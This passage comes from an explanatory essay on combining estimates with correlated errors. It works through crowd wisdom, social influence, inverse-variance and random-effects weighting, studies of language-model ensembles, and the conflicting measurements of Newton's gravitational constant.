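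If 100 firms each produce ten valuations of a company, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 within a firm but are independent between firms, the average of all 1,000 has a variance of $0.0091\sigma^2$. It is about as precise as the average of 110 independent valuations. If all 1,000 errors instead had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, perhaps because every firm used the same optimistic growth forecast, the average would be only about as precise as that of five independent valuations. Weak correlation among all the estimates increases the variance of the average far more than strong correlation within many small clusters.

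In the first case, the buyer can keep improving the average by finding more firms, but more valuations from the same 100 firms would raise the effective number only from 110 to 111. The balance between firms also matters. If one firm supplies 30 per cent of the valuations however many the buyer collects, its correlated errors alone limit the pool to the equivalent of at most 12 independent estimates. The vanishing-weight condition therefore applies here to the total weight of each cluster.

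Correlation that fades with distance is fairly harmless too. If people guess in a queue and each person's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next person's, 0.25 with the one after, and so on, the variance of the average is about $3\sigma^2/n$. The average still converges to the truth, but it takes about three times as many people to reach the same variance as with independent errors.

Many models forecast COVID-19 in the United States, but their errors fell into a few clusters. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) compared the errors of models that had submitted weekly case forecasts to a hub run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average correlation within a group was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. They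 attribute the similarity to modellers using a small set of methods and the same surveillance data, and to incentives that reward each modeller for accuracy alone.

They also report the accuracy of the hub's combined forecast from April 2020 to November 2021, when it drew on 28 models. The median model's error was 87 per cent of that of a naive forecast that repeated the latest figure. The combined forecast's was 66 per cent, and the best single model's was 67 per cent. For 28 equally good models with a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives about 68 per cent for the combination. The match is partly luck, because the accuracy figures come from death forecasts and the correlation from case forecasts. Still, the correlation seems enough to explain why the combined forecast barely beat the best single model.

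### When the situation misleads everyone

A shared error can also come from an occasional event, such as bad light or a false rumour, that pushes everyone the same way. Dietrich and List treat this case with a theorem about how likely the median is to be exactly right when estimates come in steps, such as whole pounds.

A person counts as competent on a question if their chance of underestimating is below one half and so is their chance of overestimating. A competent judge can still seldom be exactly right, such as one who is too low 40 per cent of the time, too high 40 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent of the time. If all the judges are like this and err independently, the median is too high only when more than half of them are too high, and the chance of this tends to zero as the group grows. The same is true of the median being too low, so the chance that it is exactly right tends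 to one.

Dietrich and List call the assumptions behind this result "very unrealistic", since people talk to one another and rely on the same evidence. To repair the result, they define the situation that the judges face to include every common cause as well as the true value. Once this situation is fixed, nothing else links the judges' errors, so they are independent again. But a judge's competence now varies from one situation to another, and some situations are misleading.

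They therefore assume only a tendency to be competent. For each of the two chances, a value above one half must be at least as probable as the value equally far below it. Their Theorem 5 states that, for independent and equally able judges of this kind, the median of a larger group is at least as likely to be right as that of a smaller one. But this chance does not approach certainty as the group grows unless the judges are competent in every situation.

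An example shows both halves of the theorem. Suppose judges are estimating the weight of an ox. On nine days in ten, each judge has a 40 per cent chance of guessing too low, a 20 per cent chance of being exactly right and a 40 per cent chance of guessing too high. On the other days the light makes every ox look heavy, and the chances are 20, 20 and 60 per cent. A single judge is exactly right 20 per cent of the time on either kind of day. The median of a large group is almost always right on ordinary days and almost always too high on misleading ones. Overall, the median of 101 judges is right about 87 per cent of the time, and no group of any size is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

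If the proportions were reversed, with nine misleading days in ten, larger crowds would do worse than single judges, and their chance of being right would fall towards 10 per cent. Dietrich and List make the independence assumption very easy to accept by including common causes in the situation, but anyone using the theorem still has to find out how often situations mislead, because a large crowd's accuracy depends on it.

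A different quantile can replace the median when people lean in a known direction. In the example, the 30th percentile of the guesses would be the right choice on misleading days, when 60 per cent of the judges are too high, but it would be too low on ordinary days. A correction for shared error therefore works only if the user can tell which kind of day it is.

### What crowds gain from size

When shared error is small, most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. In *Collective intelligence of random small crowds*, workers on the online labour market Mechanical Turk each answered single items from an intelligence test, and the researchers combined the answers by majority vote in virtual groups of 1 to 24. On average, a group of six scored one standard deviation above the mean of the general population. The workers were sampled at random and answered separately, which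 are good conditions for a crowd.

*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,707 people gave about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the populations of countries to the prices of products. More than 100 people on average answered each question without seeing anyone else's answer. On the numerical questions, the median answer beat 66 per cent of the individuals and missed the truth by 22 per cent on average. The experiment didn't vary the size of the crowd, but a hundred people are enough to remove most of the independent noise, so much of the 22 per cent was probably shared error that would have remained with a thousand people.

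Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, varied the team size, using language models instead of people. They gave 15 openly available models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, with true answers from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$, and collected 2.5 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model. They measured errors in powers of ten and pooled each team's answers with the geometric mean. For the median model, a team of thirty had an error only 1.7 per cent smaller than that of a single copy, and the largest reduction was 5.4 per cent. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on every question, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 per cent.

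The reason is a shared error of the form $\theta + c$. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around the model's average answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 for team-mates' deviations from it. But that average was wrong by an amount that differed from question to question. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model therefore had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. For two answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty of those would be equivalent to 1.65.

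All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching near two million. This pattern accounted for only about a sixth of the shared error. The rest came from particular questions on which the models made similar errors. The models were small (at most 72 billion parameters) and had to answer without extended reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

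### Seeing other people's estimates

Sharing estimates before pooling them is one way in which errors become correlated. Two well-known experiments on it reached different conclusions.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. The students sat in cubicles and answered each of six factual questions five times, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They earned money for estimates within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw the group's average in one condition, every individual estimate in another, and nothing about the others' answers in the third.

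When students saw one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the error of the group's geometric mean barely changed. The students also grew more confident. Lorenz and colleagues ranked each group's 12 estimates and scored how centrally the truth lay among them, from 0 if it was outside the range to 6 if it was between the two middle estimates. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point, so the range of estimates became a worse guide to where the truth lay.

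The exchange reduced the personal errors $u_i$ but did not change the shared error $c$. The shared error was large from the start, as the geometric mean of the students' first estimates was 12 to 55 per cent below the truth on all six questions.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone was equally influential, a centralised network, where a few people held prominent positions, or a control group. They compared each person's estimates before and after any influence. Simoiu and colleagues attribute what is evidently the same experiment to another author and report that it had 34 groups of 40 people. In the centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended on the accuracy of the few people at the centre. In the decentralised networks, the average estimate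 became more accurate. Becker and colleagues concluded that influence can produce better group judgments than independence.

Simple arithmetic explains how both results are possible. If everybody moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the spread shrinks but the average stays the same. For the average to improve, people with better estimates have to move less than the others. Suppose two people guess 1200 and 1300 lb for the 1197 lb ox. If both move halfway to their average of 1250, the average remains 1250. If the first is confident and stays at 1200 while the second moves to 1275, the average drops to 1237.5. If instead the less accurate person stays put and the other moves, the average gets worse.

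The two studies' results also differ less than their conclusions. The Zurich groups had no centre either, and their collective error did decline slightly, mostly among the students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this decline was an accident of the questions they asked. The students saw the ordinary mean, which a few huge guesses had pulled far above the truth (838 murders on one question, when the true number was 198). Most students had guessed too low, so moving towards the mean happened to take them in the right direction.

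*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. It found that the effect of social influence depended on the combination of how centralised the influence was and how the first estimates were distributed, so neither fact alone predicts whether talking will help.

The order in which people answer can also matter. In one condition of an experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, each person saw the crowd's current median, or its most popular answers, before replying. The first three people saw nothing. When those three happened to do badly, the crowd never recovered, whereas crowds shown only the three latest or three most confident answers did. The final median in the consensus condition beat 63 per cent of the people who had answered alone, compared with 66 per cent for crowds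 without social information. But its average error was smaller, at 19 per cent against 22, so the evidence against showing the consensus is weaker than the comparison with individuals suggests.

Language models that see one another's answers show the Zurich result more clearly. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read their team-mates' answers and revise twice. The spread within a typical team fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error was unchanged to two decimal places.

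### Testing sources on questions with known answers

Comparing estimates of one quantity with each other does not show the error they share, so the only way to measure it is to compare the same sources' estimates of other quantities with the true values. The table shows the percentage errors of three imaginary valuers on five companies whose true values later became known.

| Valuer | Company 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average error | Variance around the average |
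|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +12 | −2 | +8 | +4 | +3 | +5 | 28 |
| Ben | +10 | −4 | +9 | +1 | +4 | +4 | 33.5 |
| Cleo | −3 | +5 | +11 | −9 | +11 | +3 | 78 |

Each valuer's average error estimates that valuer's bias. All three value companies too high on average, so pooling them would keep a bias of about 4 per cent, which the user can subtract from the next valuation. The rest of the error varies from company to company, and here Ada's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.95. The user can't subtract this part, because its size and sign on the next company are unknown, and can only reduce it by adding sources whose errors fall on different companies.

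Once the biases are subtracted, the average of Ada and Ben has an error variance of 29.9, higher than Ada's alone. The average of Ada and Cleo has a variance of 22, even though Cleo is by far the least accurate of the three. Adding Ben lowers that only to 21.3. In general, averaging a source with an uncorrelated one that has twice its error variance works as well as averaging it with an equally precise one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with its own.

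This preference for a source with different errors makes sense mainly among sources of roughly equal accuracy. Even if two sources' errors are uncorrelated, their simple average is worse than the better source alone when the other's error variance is more than three times as large. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd (2026)* reports that, on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, the strongest teams of language models combined forecasters that were both accurate and decorrelated. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6 per cent lower than those models achieved in single-model teams, but no mixture significantly beat a team of only the best model. Among the five-model mixtures, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors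 hardly mattered.

Five questions are too few for a reliable test. A bias estimated from $K$ questions has an error variance of $\sigma^2/K$. For Cleo this is 15.6, which exceeds the square of her apparent bias ($3^2 = 9$), so subtracting that bias could easily make her estimates less accurate. Estimating correlations takes even more data. With 20 questions and a true correlation of 0.6, the measured correlation can easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, so a large pool could appear to be worth anywhere from 1.25 to 3.3 independent estimates.

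Where no record exists, someone has to judge the correlations. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared several ways of asking people to do this. Answers varied less when people stated the correlation directly than when it was derived from other judgments. Training helped somewhat, as did averaging the results of several methods.

Probability forecasts can have correlated errors even when the forecasters share no mistake. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to three language models from different companies, all since superseded, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70 per cent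 chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events, and facts that all the forecasters know also contribute.

Old questions may also make the sources look more accurate than they are. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions because their answers had probably appeared in the models' training data. Excluding these questions left the correlation about the same, at 0.78, but raised the models' average squared errors from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25.

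More generally, the test fails when past questions don't resemble the present one. The language models that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied guess too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, so someone who scored them only on small quantities would wrongly lower their estimates of large ones. Dudley and Eisenberg warn that correlations between epidemic models shift over time and between forecast targets, and recommend measuring them over a moving window of recent forecasts. A company's true value usually becomes known only when somebody buys it, and valuers may make different mistakes about companies that nobody wants.

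A shared cause of error is hardest to detect when it is rare. If one situation in fifty misleads everybody, a record of 20 questions has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such situation. The valuers' errors would then look nearly independent in the record, but they would still all be wrong in the same direction on one question in fifty.

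## Choosing weights from known or reported reliabilities

A user who knows how reliable each estimate is can give more weight to the better ones. For example, a buyer may have measured the valuers' errors on past companies, and laboratories and clinical trials usually publish a standard error with each result. How much the weighting helps depends on how much the sources differ in reliability and on whether the stated reliabilities are right.

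### Two estimates with known standard errors

Take two unbiased estimates, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the pooled variance is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

With independent errors the last term is zero, and the inverse-variance weights make the variance as small as possible:

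$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

In *Combining Estimates*, a talk for actuaries, Struppeck (2014) applies these weights to an estimate of 250 with a standard error of 30 and one of 275 with a standard error of 40. These could be valuations of a company in millions of pounds. The weights are 1600/2500 = 0.64 and 900/2500 = 0.36, so the pooled value is 259, with a variance of 576 and a standard error of 24.

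The simple average is 262.5 with a standard error of 25, so the weights hardly matter here. They matter when some sources are much more reliable than others. If the second valuation had a standard error of 90, the simple average's standard error would be 47, much worse than that of the first valuation alone, while the weighted average's would be 28.

The same figures come out of Bayes's rule. Suppose the buyer starts with no opinion about the company's worth and the errors are normal. After the first valuation, the buyer's beliefs form a normal curve centred on 250 with a standard deviation of 30. Bayes's rule multiplies this curve by the probability of seeing a valuation of 275 at each possible worth θ. Multiplying the curves adds their logarithms, which gives

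$$-\frac12\left[\frac{(\theta-250)^2}{900}+\frac{(\theta-275)^2}{1600}\right]$$

plus a constant. The coefficient of $\theta^2$ in the bracket is 1/900 + 1/1600 = 1/576, so the precisions add, and the peak of the new curve is at the precision-weighted average, 259. Background knowledge enters in the same way. If similar companies have sold for about 200, give or take 60, that counts as a third estimate with a precision of 1/3600, and the result becomes 251 with a standard error of 22.

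Precisions add whether or not the estimates agree. If the second valuation had been 400 instead of 275, the formula would give 304 with the same standard error of 24. The 95 per cent range, 257 to 351, would then contain neither valuation.

### Correlated errors and negative weights

For any number of estimates, put the error variances and covariances in a matrix $\Sigma$ and write $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. The pooled variance is $w'\Sigma w$, and the weights must satisfy $\mathbf 1'w = 1$. Minimising with a Lagrange multiplier gives $\Sigma w = c\,\mathbf 1$ for some constant $c$. In words, at the best weights every estimate's error has the same covariance with the pooled error. If one estimate had a lower covariance than another, moving a little weight to it would reduce the variance. Solving for $w$ and making the weights sum to one gives the covariance weights,

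$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, prove that this variance is never larger than that of the best single estimate.

For two estimates, the weight on the second is

$$w_2^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

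The denominator is the variance of $X_1 - X_2$, which is positive. If the second estimate is less precise, its weight is therefore negative when $\rho > \sigma_1/\sigma_2$, the smaller standard error divided by the larger. At exactly that correlation, the second estimate behaves like the first with independent noise added, so it adds no information and gets no weight. For the two valuations, the threshold is 30/40 = 0.75.

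| Correlation | Weight on 250 | Weight on 275 | Pooled value | Its standard error | Standard error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 259 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 256 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 250 | 30.0 | 32.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 247 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | −0.53 | 237 | 28.4 | 34.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.09 | −1.09 | 223 | 25.3 | 34.6 |

Under these assumptions, valuations of 250 and 275 give a pooled value of 237, which is lower than either. The second valuer's errors are typically a third larger than the first's, and because the correlation is 0.9, the two errors usually have the same sign. When the second valuation is higher, the most likely explanation is therefore that both are too high, the second more so.

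The reasoning is sound, but I would be slow to trust the answer because it depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows exactly. A correlation of 0.9 measured on 20 past companies is consistent with a true correlation from about 0.76 to 0.96, and over that range the pooled value falls from 250 to 218. If the buyer has also mixed up which valuer is more precise, the right answer is 288.

The possible gain is also small compared with the possible loss. If the true correlation is 0.9, the negative weight reduces the standard error from 30 (for the first valuation alone) to 28.4. If it is 0.5, the same weights give a standard error of 39.8. They give a smaller standard error than the first valuation alone only when the true correlation is above about 0.85. Struppeck points out that 259 is always closer to the true value than at least one of the two valuations is. The same is true of any figure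 between them, but not of 237, which is further from the true value than both valuations if the company is worth more than 256. A cautious user can require every weight to be zero or more, which in this case means using only the first valuation.

Ignoring a moderate correlation makes the estimate only slightly worse, but it understates the uncertainty. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the buyer uses inverse-variance weights, the standard error is 29.2, against 28.8 for the best weights, but the formula for independent errors gives 24. A bound from Claeskens and colleagues implies that, for any pair of estimates with correlation $\rho$, the variance with inverse-variance weights is at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the best possible. The limit is a third above the best possible variance at a correlation of 0.5, but more than five times the best possible at 0.9.

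### How wrong the weights can be

Because $\Sigma w^*$ is a constant times $\mathbf 1$, the cost of using the wrong weights has a simple form. For any weights that sum to one,

$$w'\Sigma w = w^{*\prime}\Sigma w^* + (w-w^*)'\Sigma(w-w^*)$$

For two estimates, an error in the weight adds variance equal to the squared error times the variance of $X_1-X_2$. For the two independent valuations, the variance of the difference is 2500. The simple average's weight differs from the best weight by 0.14, so it adds $0.14^2\times 2500 = 49$, the difference between its variance of 625 and the minimum of 576.

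Unequal weights therefore beat the simple average as long as the weight on the first valuation is between 0.5 and 0.78. A weight of 0.78 would be right if the second standard error were 1.88 times the first, but the true ratio is 1.33. So the buyer has to know which valuer is more precise, but can overstate the ratio by about 40 per cent before the simple average does better.

With more than two estimates and independent errors, a weighted average beats the simple average if each weight lies between the equal weight and the best one. This makes it attractive for the buyer to compromise by going only halfway from equal weights to the weights they believe in. For the two valuations, the result beats the simple average however much the buyer overrates the first valuer, provided the first really is the better one.

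Estimated weights also vary by chance. Claeskens and colleagues show that a weight independent of the estimates adds its variance times the variance of $X_1-X_2$ to the pooled variance. A weight that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.14 adds the same 49, which cancels the gain from weighting. This is one reason why weights learned from past forecasts often do worse than the simple average.

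### Standard errors from a few readings

Laboratories often compute a standard error from the scatter of their own readings. Suppose laboratory $i$ takes $m_i$ readings, with mean $\bar X_i$ and sample variance $S_i^2$. In 1959 the statisticians Franklin Graybill and R. B. Deal studied the natural way to pool two such means, which puts the sample variances where the true ones should be:

$$\hat\theta_{GD} = \frac{\bar X_1\, m_1/S_1^2 + \bar X_2\, m_2/S_2^2}{m_1/S_1^2 + m_2/S_2^2}$$

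For normal readings, the mean and the scatter of a sample are independent, so the weights are independent of the means and the pooled estimate is unbiased. Its variance is smaller than that of either laboratory's mean, whatever the true variances, if both laboratories take at least 11 readings. (Ten at one laboratory will do if the other has at least 19.)

The condition guards against the case in which one laboratory is much less precise than the other, so that its mean should get almost no weight. If that laboratory takes only three or four readings, they will sometimes agree closely by luck, and the estimator will then give its mean a large weight. With few readings, these accidents add more error than the less precise laboratory's information removes.

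When two laboratories are equally precise and each takes $m$ readings, the variance of the Graybill–Deal estimator is exactly $1 + 1/m$ times that of the simple average. Estimating the weights therefore increases the variance by a third with three readings each, and by about 9 per cent with eleven.

### Estimates that disagree by more than their stated errors

Published standard errors can also be too small because the laboratory overlooked something. When several estimates of one quantity are available, their disagreement gives a check. Cochran's Q measures the spread around the inverse-variance average $\hat\theta$ in units of the stated errors:

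$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(X_i-\hat\theta)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are independent and normal with the stated sizes, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so its average is $n-1$. The valuations of 250 and 275 give a Q of 0.25, which is unremarkable. Valuations of 250 and 400 give a Q of 9, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 370 times.

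The older of two common repairs, proposed by the physicist Raymond Birge in 1932, multiplies every stated standard error by the same factor, usually the Birge ratio $\sqrt{Q/(n-1)}$. This does not change the weights, so it does not change the pooled value. For the estimates 250 and 400, the ratio is 3, so the pooled value remains 304 and its standard error rises from 24 to 72.

The random-effects model instead gives each source an error of its own in addition to the stated one:

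$$X_i = \theta + \lambda_i + e_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Each estimate then has the variance $\tau^2+\sigma_i^2$, and the best weights are proportional to $1/(\tau^2+\sigma_i^2)$. When $\tau$ is large compared with the stated errors, these weights are nearly equal.

The user has to estimate $\tau$ from the disagreement. The DerSimonian–Laird procedure, the usual choice in medical meta-analysis (the pooling of results from separate trials), picks the $\tau^2$ at which Q would equal its expected value. With $p_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$, this is

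$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(n-1)}{\sum p_i - \sum p_i^2/\sum p_i}$$

or zero if that is negative. For 250 and 400 it gives $\tau = 100$. The weights become 0.52 and 0.48, and the pooled value is 323 with a standard error of 75. An estimate of $\tau$ from two sources is of course little better than a guess.

Under random effects, accuracy depends mainly on the number of sources. Even if unlimited readings reduced every source's stated error to zero, the pooled variance would still be $\tau^2/n$. The pooled estimate converges to θ plus the long-run average of the sources' own errors $\lambda_i$, so it converges to the true value only if that average is zero. The model assumes this, but neither Q nor $\tau$ can test it, because an error common to all the sources leaves their disagreement unchanged. The speed-of-light measurements behind Birge's mistaken 1942 value agreed with one another, so a Birge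 ratio could not have revealed the error.

### Newton's gravitational constant

Physicists have tried for more than 225 years to measure Newton's gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) reports that G has the largest relative uncertainty, 2.2 parts in 100,000, of all the physical constants whose recommended values are published by the Committee on Data of the International Science Council (CODATA).

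Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, list 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, the oldest from 1982. They range from 6.67191 to 6.67559 (all values of G here and below are in units of $10^{-11}$ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). Their standard deviation is 0.00109, about four times the median stated error of 0.00026. Q is 198, where about 15 would be expected if the stated errors were accurate, and the Birge ratio is 3.6.

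Inverse-variance weighting gives a pooled value of 6.67429 with a standard error of 0.00004. Two 2018 measurements from one Chinese university get 47 per cent of the weight, and they differ from each other by 2.7 standard errors.

For G, CODATA keeps these weights but multiplies the stated errors by 3.9, so that no measurement lies more than two enlarged standard errors from the pooled value. A French measurement published in 2014 lies 7.8 stated errors away, which sets the factor at 7.8/2 = 3.9. Merkatas and colleagues think this rule is too strict, because 16 sound measurements would fail it 53 per cent of the time. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) gives the current value of G as 6.67430 with a standard error of 0.00015, unchanged from 2018. Other constants need smaller factors, such as 2.5 for the fine-structure constant.

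Some of the 16 experiments share equipment or staff, so their errors are correlated. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) used the published correlations and got almost the same result, with a Q of 195.7 and a Birge ratio of 3.61. Without the French measurement, the ratio is still 3.07.

The choice between the repairs changes the answer by more than CODATA's stated uncertainty:

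| Rule | Weight on the two most precise | Pooled G | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance, errors as stated | 47% | 6.67429 | 0.00004 |
| The same, stated errors × 3.9 | 47% | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 17% | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Simple average | 12.5% | 6.67377 | 0.00027 |

Multiplying the errors makes sense if every laboratory understates its error by a similar factor, so that the most careful are still the best. Random effects make sense if each laboratory has a hidden error of about the same size, however small its stated one. The G data fit the first model somewhat better. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) compared the two models on the 16 values using 120 small training subsets, and found that random effects fitted better in only 13. Kumar likewise found that a common factor fitted better than a fixed extra error, though not overwhelmingly.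 Merkatas and colleagues prefer a third model, in which the hidden error is smaller for some measurements and larger for others. It gives 6.67408 with a standard error of 0.00024. They estimate that the spread between the results of reasonable statistical methods is about 78 per cent of the typical standard error those methods report.

Researchers later found several of the hidden errors. A Chinese group published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999 and raised it to 6.6723 ± 0.0009 in 2005, after allowing for the air that the heavy masses displaced and for their uneven density. The change was more than three times the original standard error. An American group corrected two miscalculated effects in its 2010 result and nearly doubled the stated error. The French group had applied one correction twice.

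Some of the errors were in the same direction. Many of the experiments hang a weight from a thin fibre and measure how far gravity twists the fibre or how fast the weight swings. The fibre is not perfectly elastic, and CODATA's adjustments for this effect lowered the results of three experiments, from 1982, 1997 and 2005. If nobody had noticed, more experiments of the same design would have pulled the average towards a wrong value while the random-effects standard error kept shrinking. Merkatas and colleagues hope that measurements based on different physical laws will help, because they are less likely to share a flaw.

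For the latest measurement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the French apparatus to Maryland and repeated the experiment. Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried about steering the result towards the French value, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from some of the measured masses. In April 2026, after ten years, the team published 6.67387, which is 0.0235 per cent below the French result. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the standard error as 0.00038. The two results are about four standard errors apart, although they came from largely the same equipment. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that the new result is closer to CODATA's value than the French one was. It is closer still to the random-effects value, but its standard error is too large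 for it to distinguish between the two.

Kumar tested whether the new result fits the older ones. NIST measured G in four ways, using copper and sapphire masses, each with the balance either free to turn or held still by a voltage. The four values run from 6.67264 to 6.67402, and they disagree by 2.9 times what their stated errors allow. If all the stated errors are correct, the chance of a result so far from the older average is about 1 in 80 million. The chance is 38 per cent if both the old and the new errors are three times as large as stated, but it is again tiny if only the old ones are. So the new measurement fits the old ones only if its own four stated errors are too small by about the same factor. NIST's overall standard error already allows for an extra effect in each configuration. Kumar predicts that the next independent measurement will miss the pooled value by about three times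 its stated error.

More measurements will help only slowly. Merkatas and colleagues quote an estimate that 13 more experiments, perhaps thirty years of work, would reduce the Birge ratio by a factor of 1.4 if all the results fell near the current average. In the random-effects model with the DerSimonian–Laird estimate $\tau = 0.00056$, the combined estimate from 16 perfectly precise laboratories would still have a standard error of 0.00014.

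### Pooling many estimates with estimated weights

Economists sometimes pool hundreds of estimates. They may collect more than 500 published results, or split a very large data set into parts and estimate the same quantity on each. *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights* (Guerre and Wang, 2026) shows that with this many estimates, estimating the weights can bias the pooled result even when each estimate is unbiased.

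The bias arises when a source's standard error depends on its own estimate. Suppose many surveys each ask 100 people a yes-or-no question, and the true share of yes answers is 10 per cent. Each survey computes its standard error from its own result. One that finds 7 per cent reports a standard error of 2.6 points, and one that finds 13 per cent reports 3.4 points. Inverse-variance weighting gives the lower result more weight, so the pooled estimate from these two is 9.2 per cent. The two surveys are equally reliable, and weighting them equally gives the true 10 per cent.

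This bias stays at about 0.8 points however many surveys are pooled, while the standard error of the pooled estimate falls with the number of surveys $n$ as $3/\sqrt n$ points. The two are equal at 14 surveys. With 100 surveys, the bias is nearly three times the standard error, so a 95 per cent confidence interval would miss the truth about three times in four.

In general, if each of $n$ estimates rests on $m$ observations, the bias from the weights is of order $1/m$, and the standard error of the pool is of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$. The ratio of bias to standard error therefore grows as $\sqrt{n/m}$, and Guerre and Wang prove that the usual confidence intervals are valid when $n$ is small compared with $m$. This limit applies to estimators whose own bias is also of order $1/m$, as it usually is, and a larger bias makes it stricter. Larger pools are possible if each source uses separate parts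 of its data for the estimate and the weight, so that the two are independent, but this can't be done from published results alone.

A second bias can appear when the sources measure different true values, as when a policy's effect varies between cities and the aim is to estimate the average effect. If sources with low true values also tend to have small standard errors, inverse-variance weighting gives them more weight, and the pooled estimate converges to a value below the average.

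Guerre and Wang's remedy is a random-effects rule. They estimate the variance between sources by subtracting the average stated variance from the observed one,

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i\hat\sigma_i^2$$

and use the weights $1/(\hat\tau^2+\hat\sigma_i^2)$. They call these weights adaptive. If all the sources share one true value, $\hat\tau^2$ shrinks quickly towards zero, the weights approach inverse-variance weights, and the pooled error falls as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. If the true values differ, the weights become nearly equal, which removes most of the second bias, and the error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. With many sources, no other weighted average has a smaller variance in either case, and the user doesn't need to decide beforehand which case applies.

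The theory requires many sources, and this data set has only 16 measurements of G. For these, this formula gives a $\hat\tau$ of about 0.0009, while DerSimonian and Laird's gives 0.00056. Merkatas and colleagues tried other methods that gave estimates as high as 0.00235.

Guerre and Wang tested the weights on simulated data with up to 600 groups of 1,000 observations, repeating each experiment 100,000 times. They estimated how strongly one factor influences a yes-or-no choice. In 55 per cent of groups, that factor was almost indistinguishable from a second one, which made the estimates much less precise. When the true value was the same in every group, inverse-variance and adaptive weights both reduced the typical error by at least 30 per cent compared with the simple average, and were nearly as accurate as analysing all the data together.

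When the true values varied between groups around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the inverse-variance average converged to about 0.94. Adding groups narrowed its confidence intervals around this wrong value, so they covered the true average less often. The adaptive weights and the simple average performed about equally well, and their 95 per cent intervals had close to the right coverage from about 30 groups on.

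In the first set of simulations, the true value was the same everywhere. With 600 groups, the simple average's 95 per cent intervals contained that value only about 91 per cent of the time, while those of the other two rules stayed above 94 per cent. The likely cause is a small bias in each group's estimate, which becomes large relative to the standard error when there are 600 groups.

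## Combining single estimates of unknown reliability

Inverse-variance and random-effects weights both need a stated standard error for each estimate, but often there is none. If a hundred strangers each send in one number, the list doesn't show who knows the subject and who is guessing. Combining the numbers then requires a rule that works without that knowledge, and the simple average can be very inaccurate.

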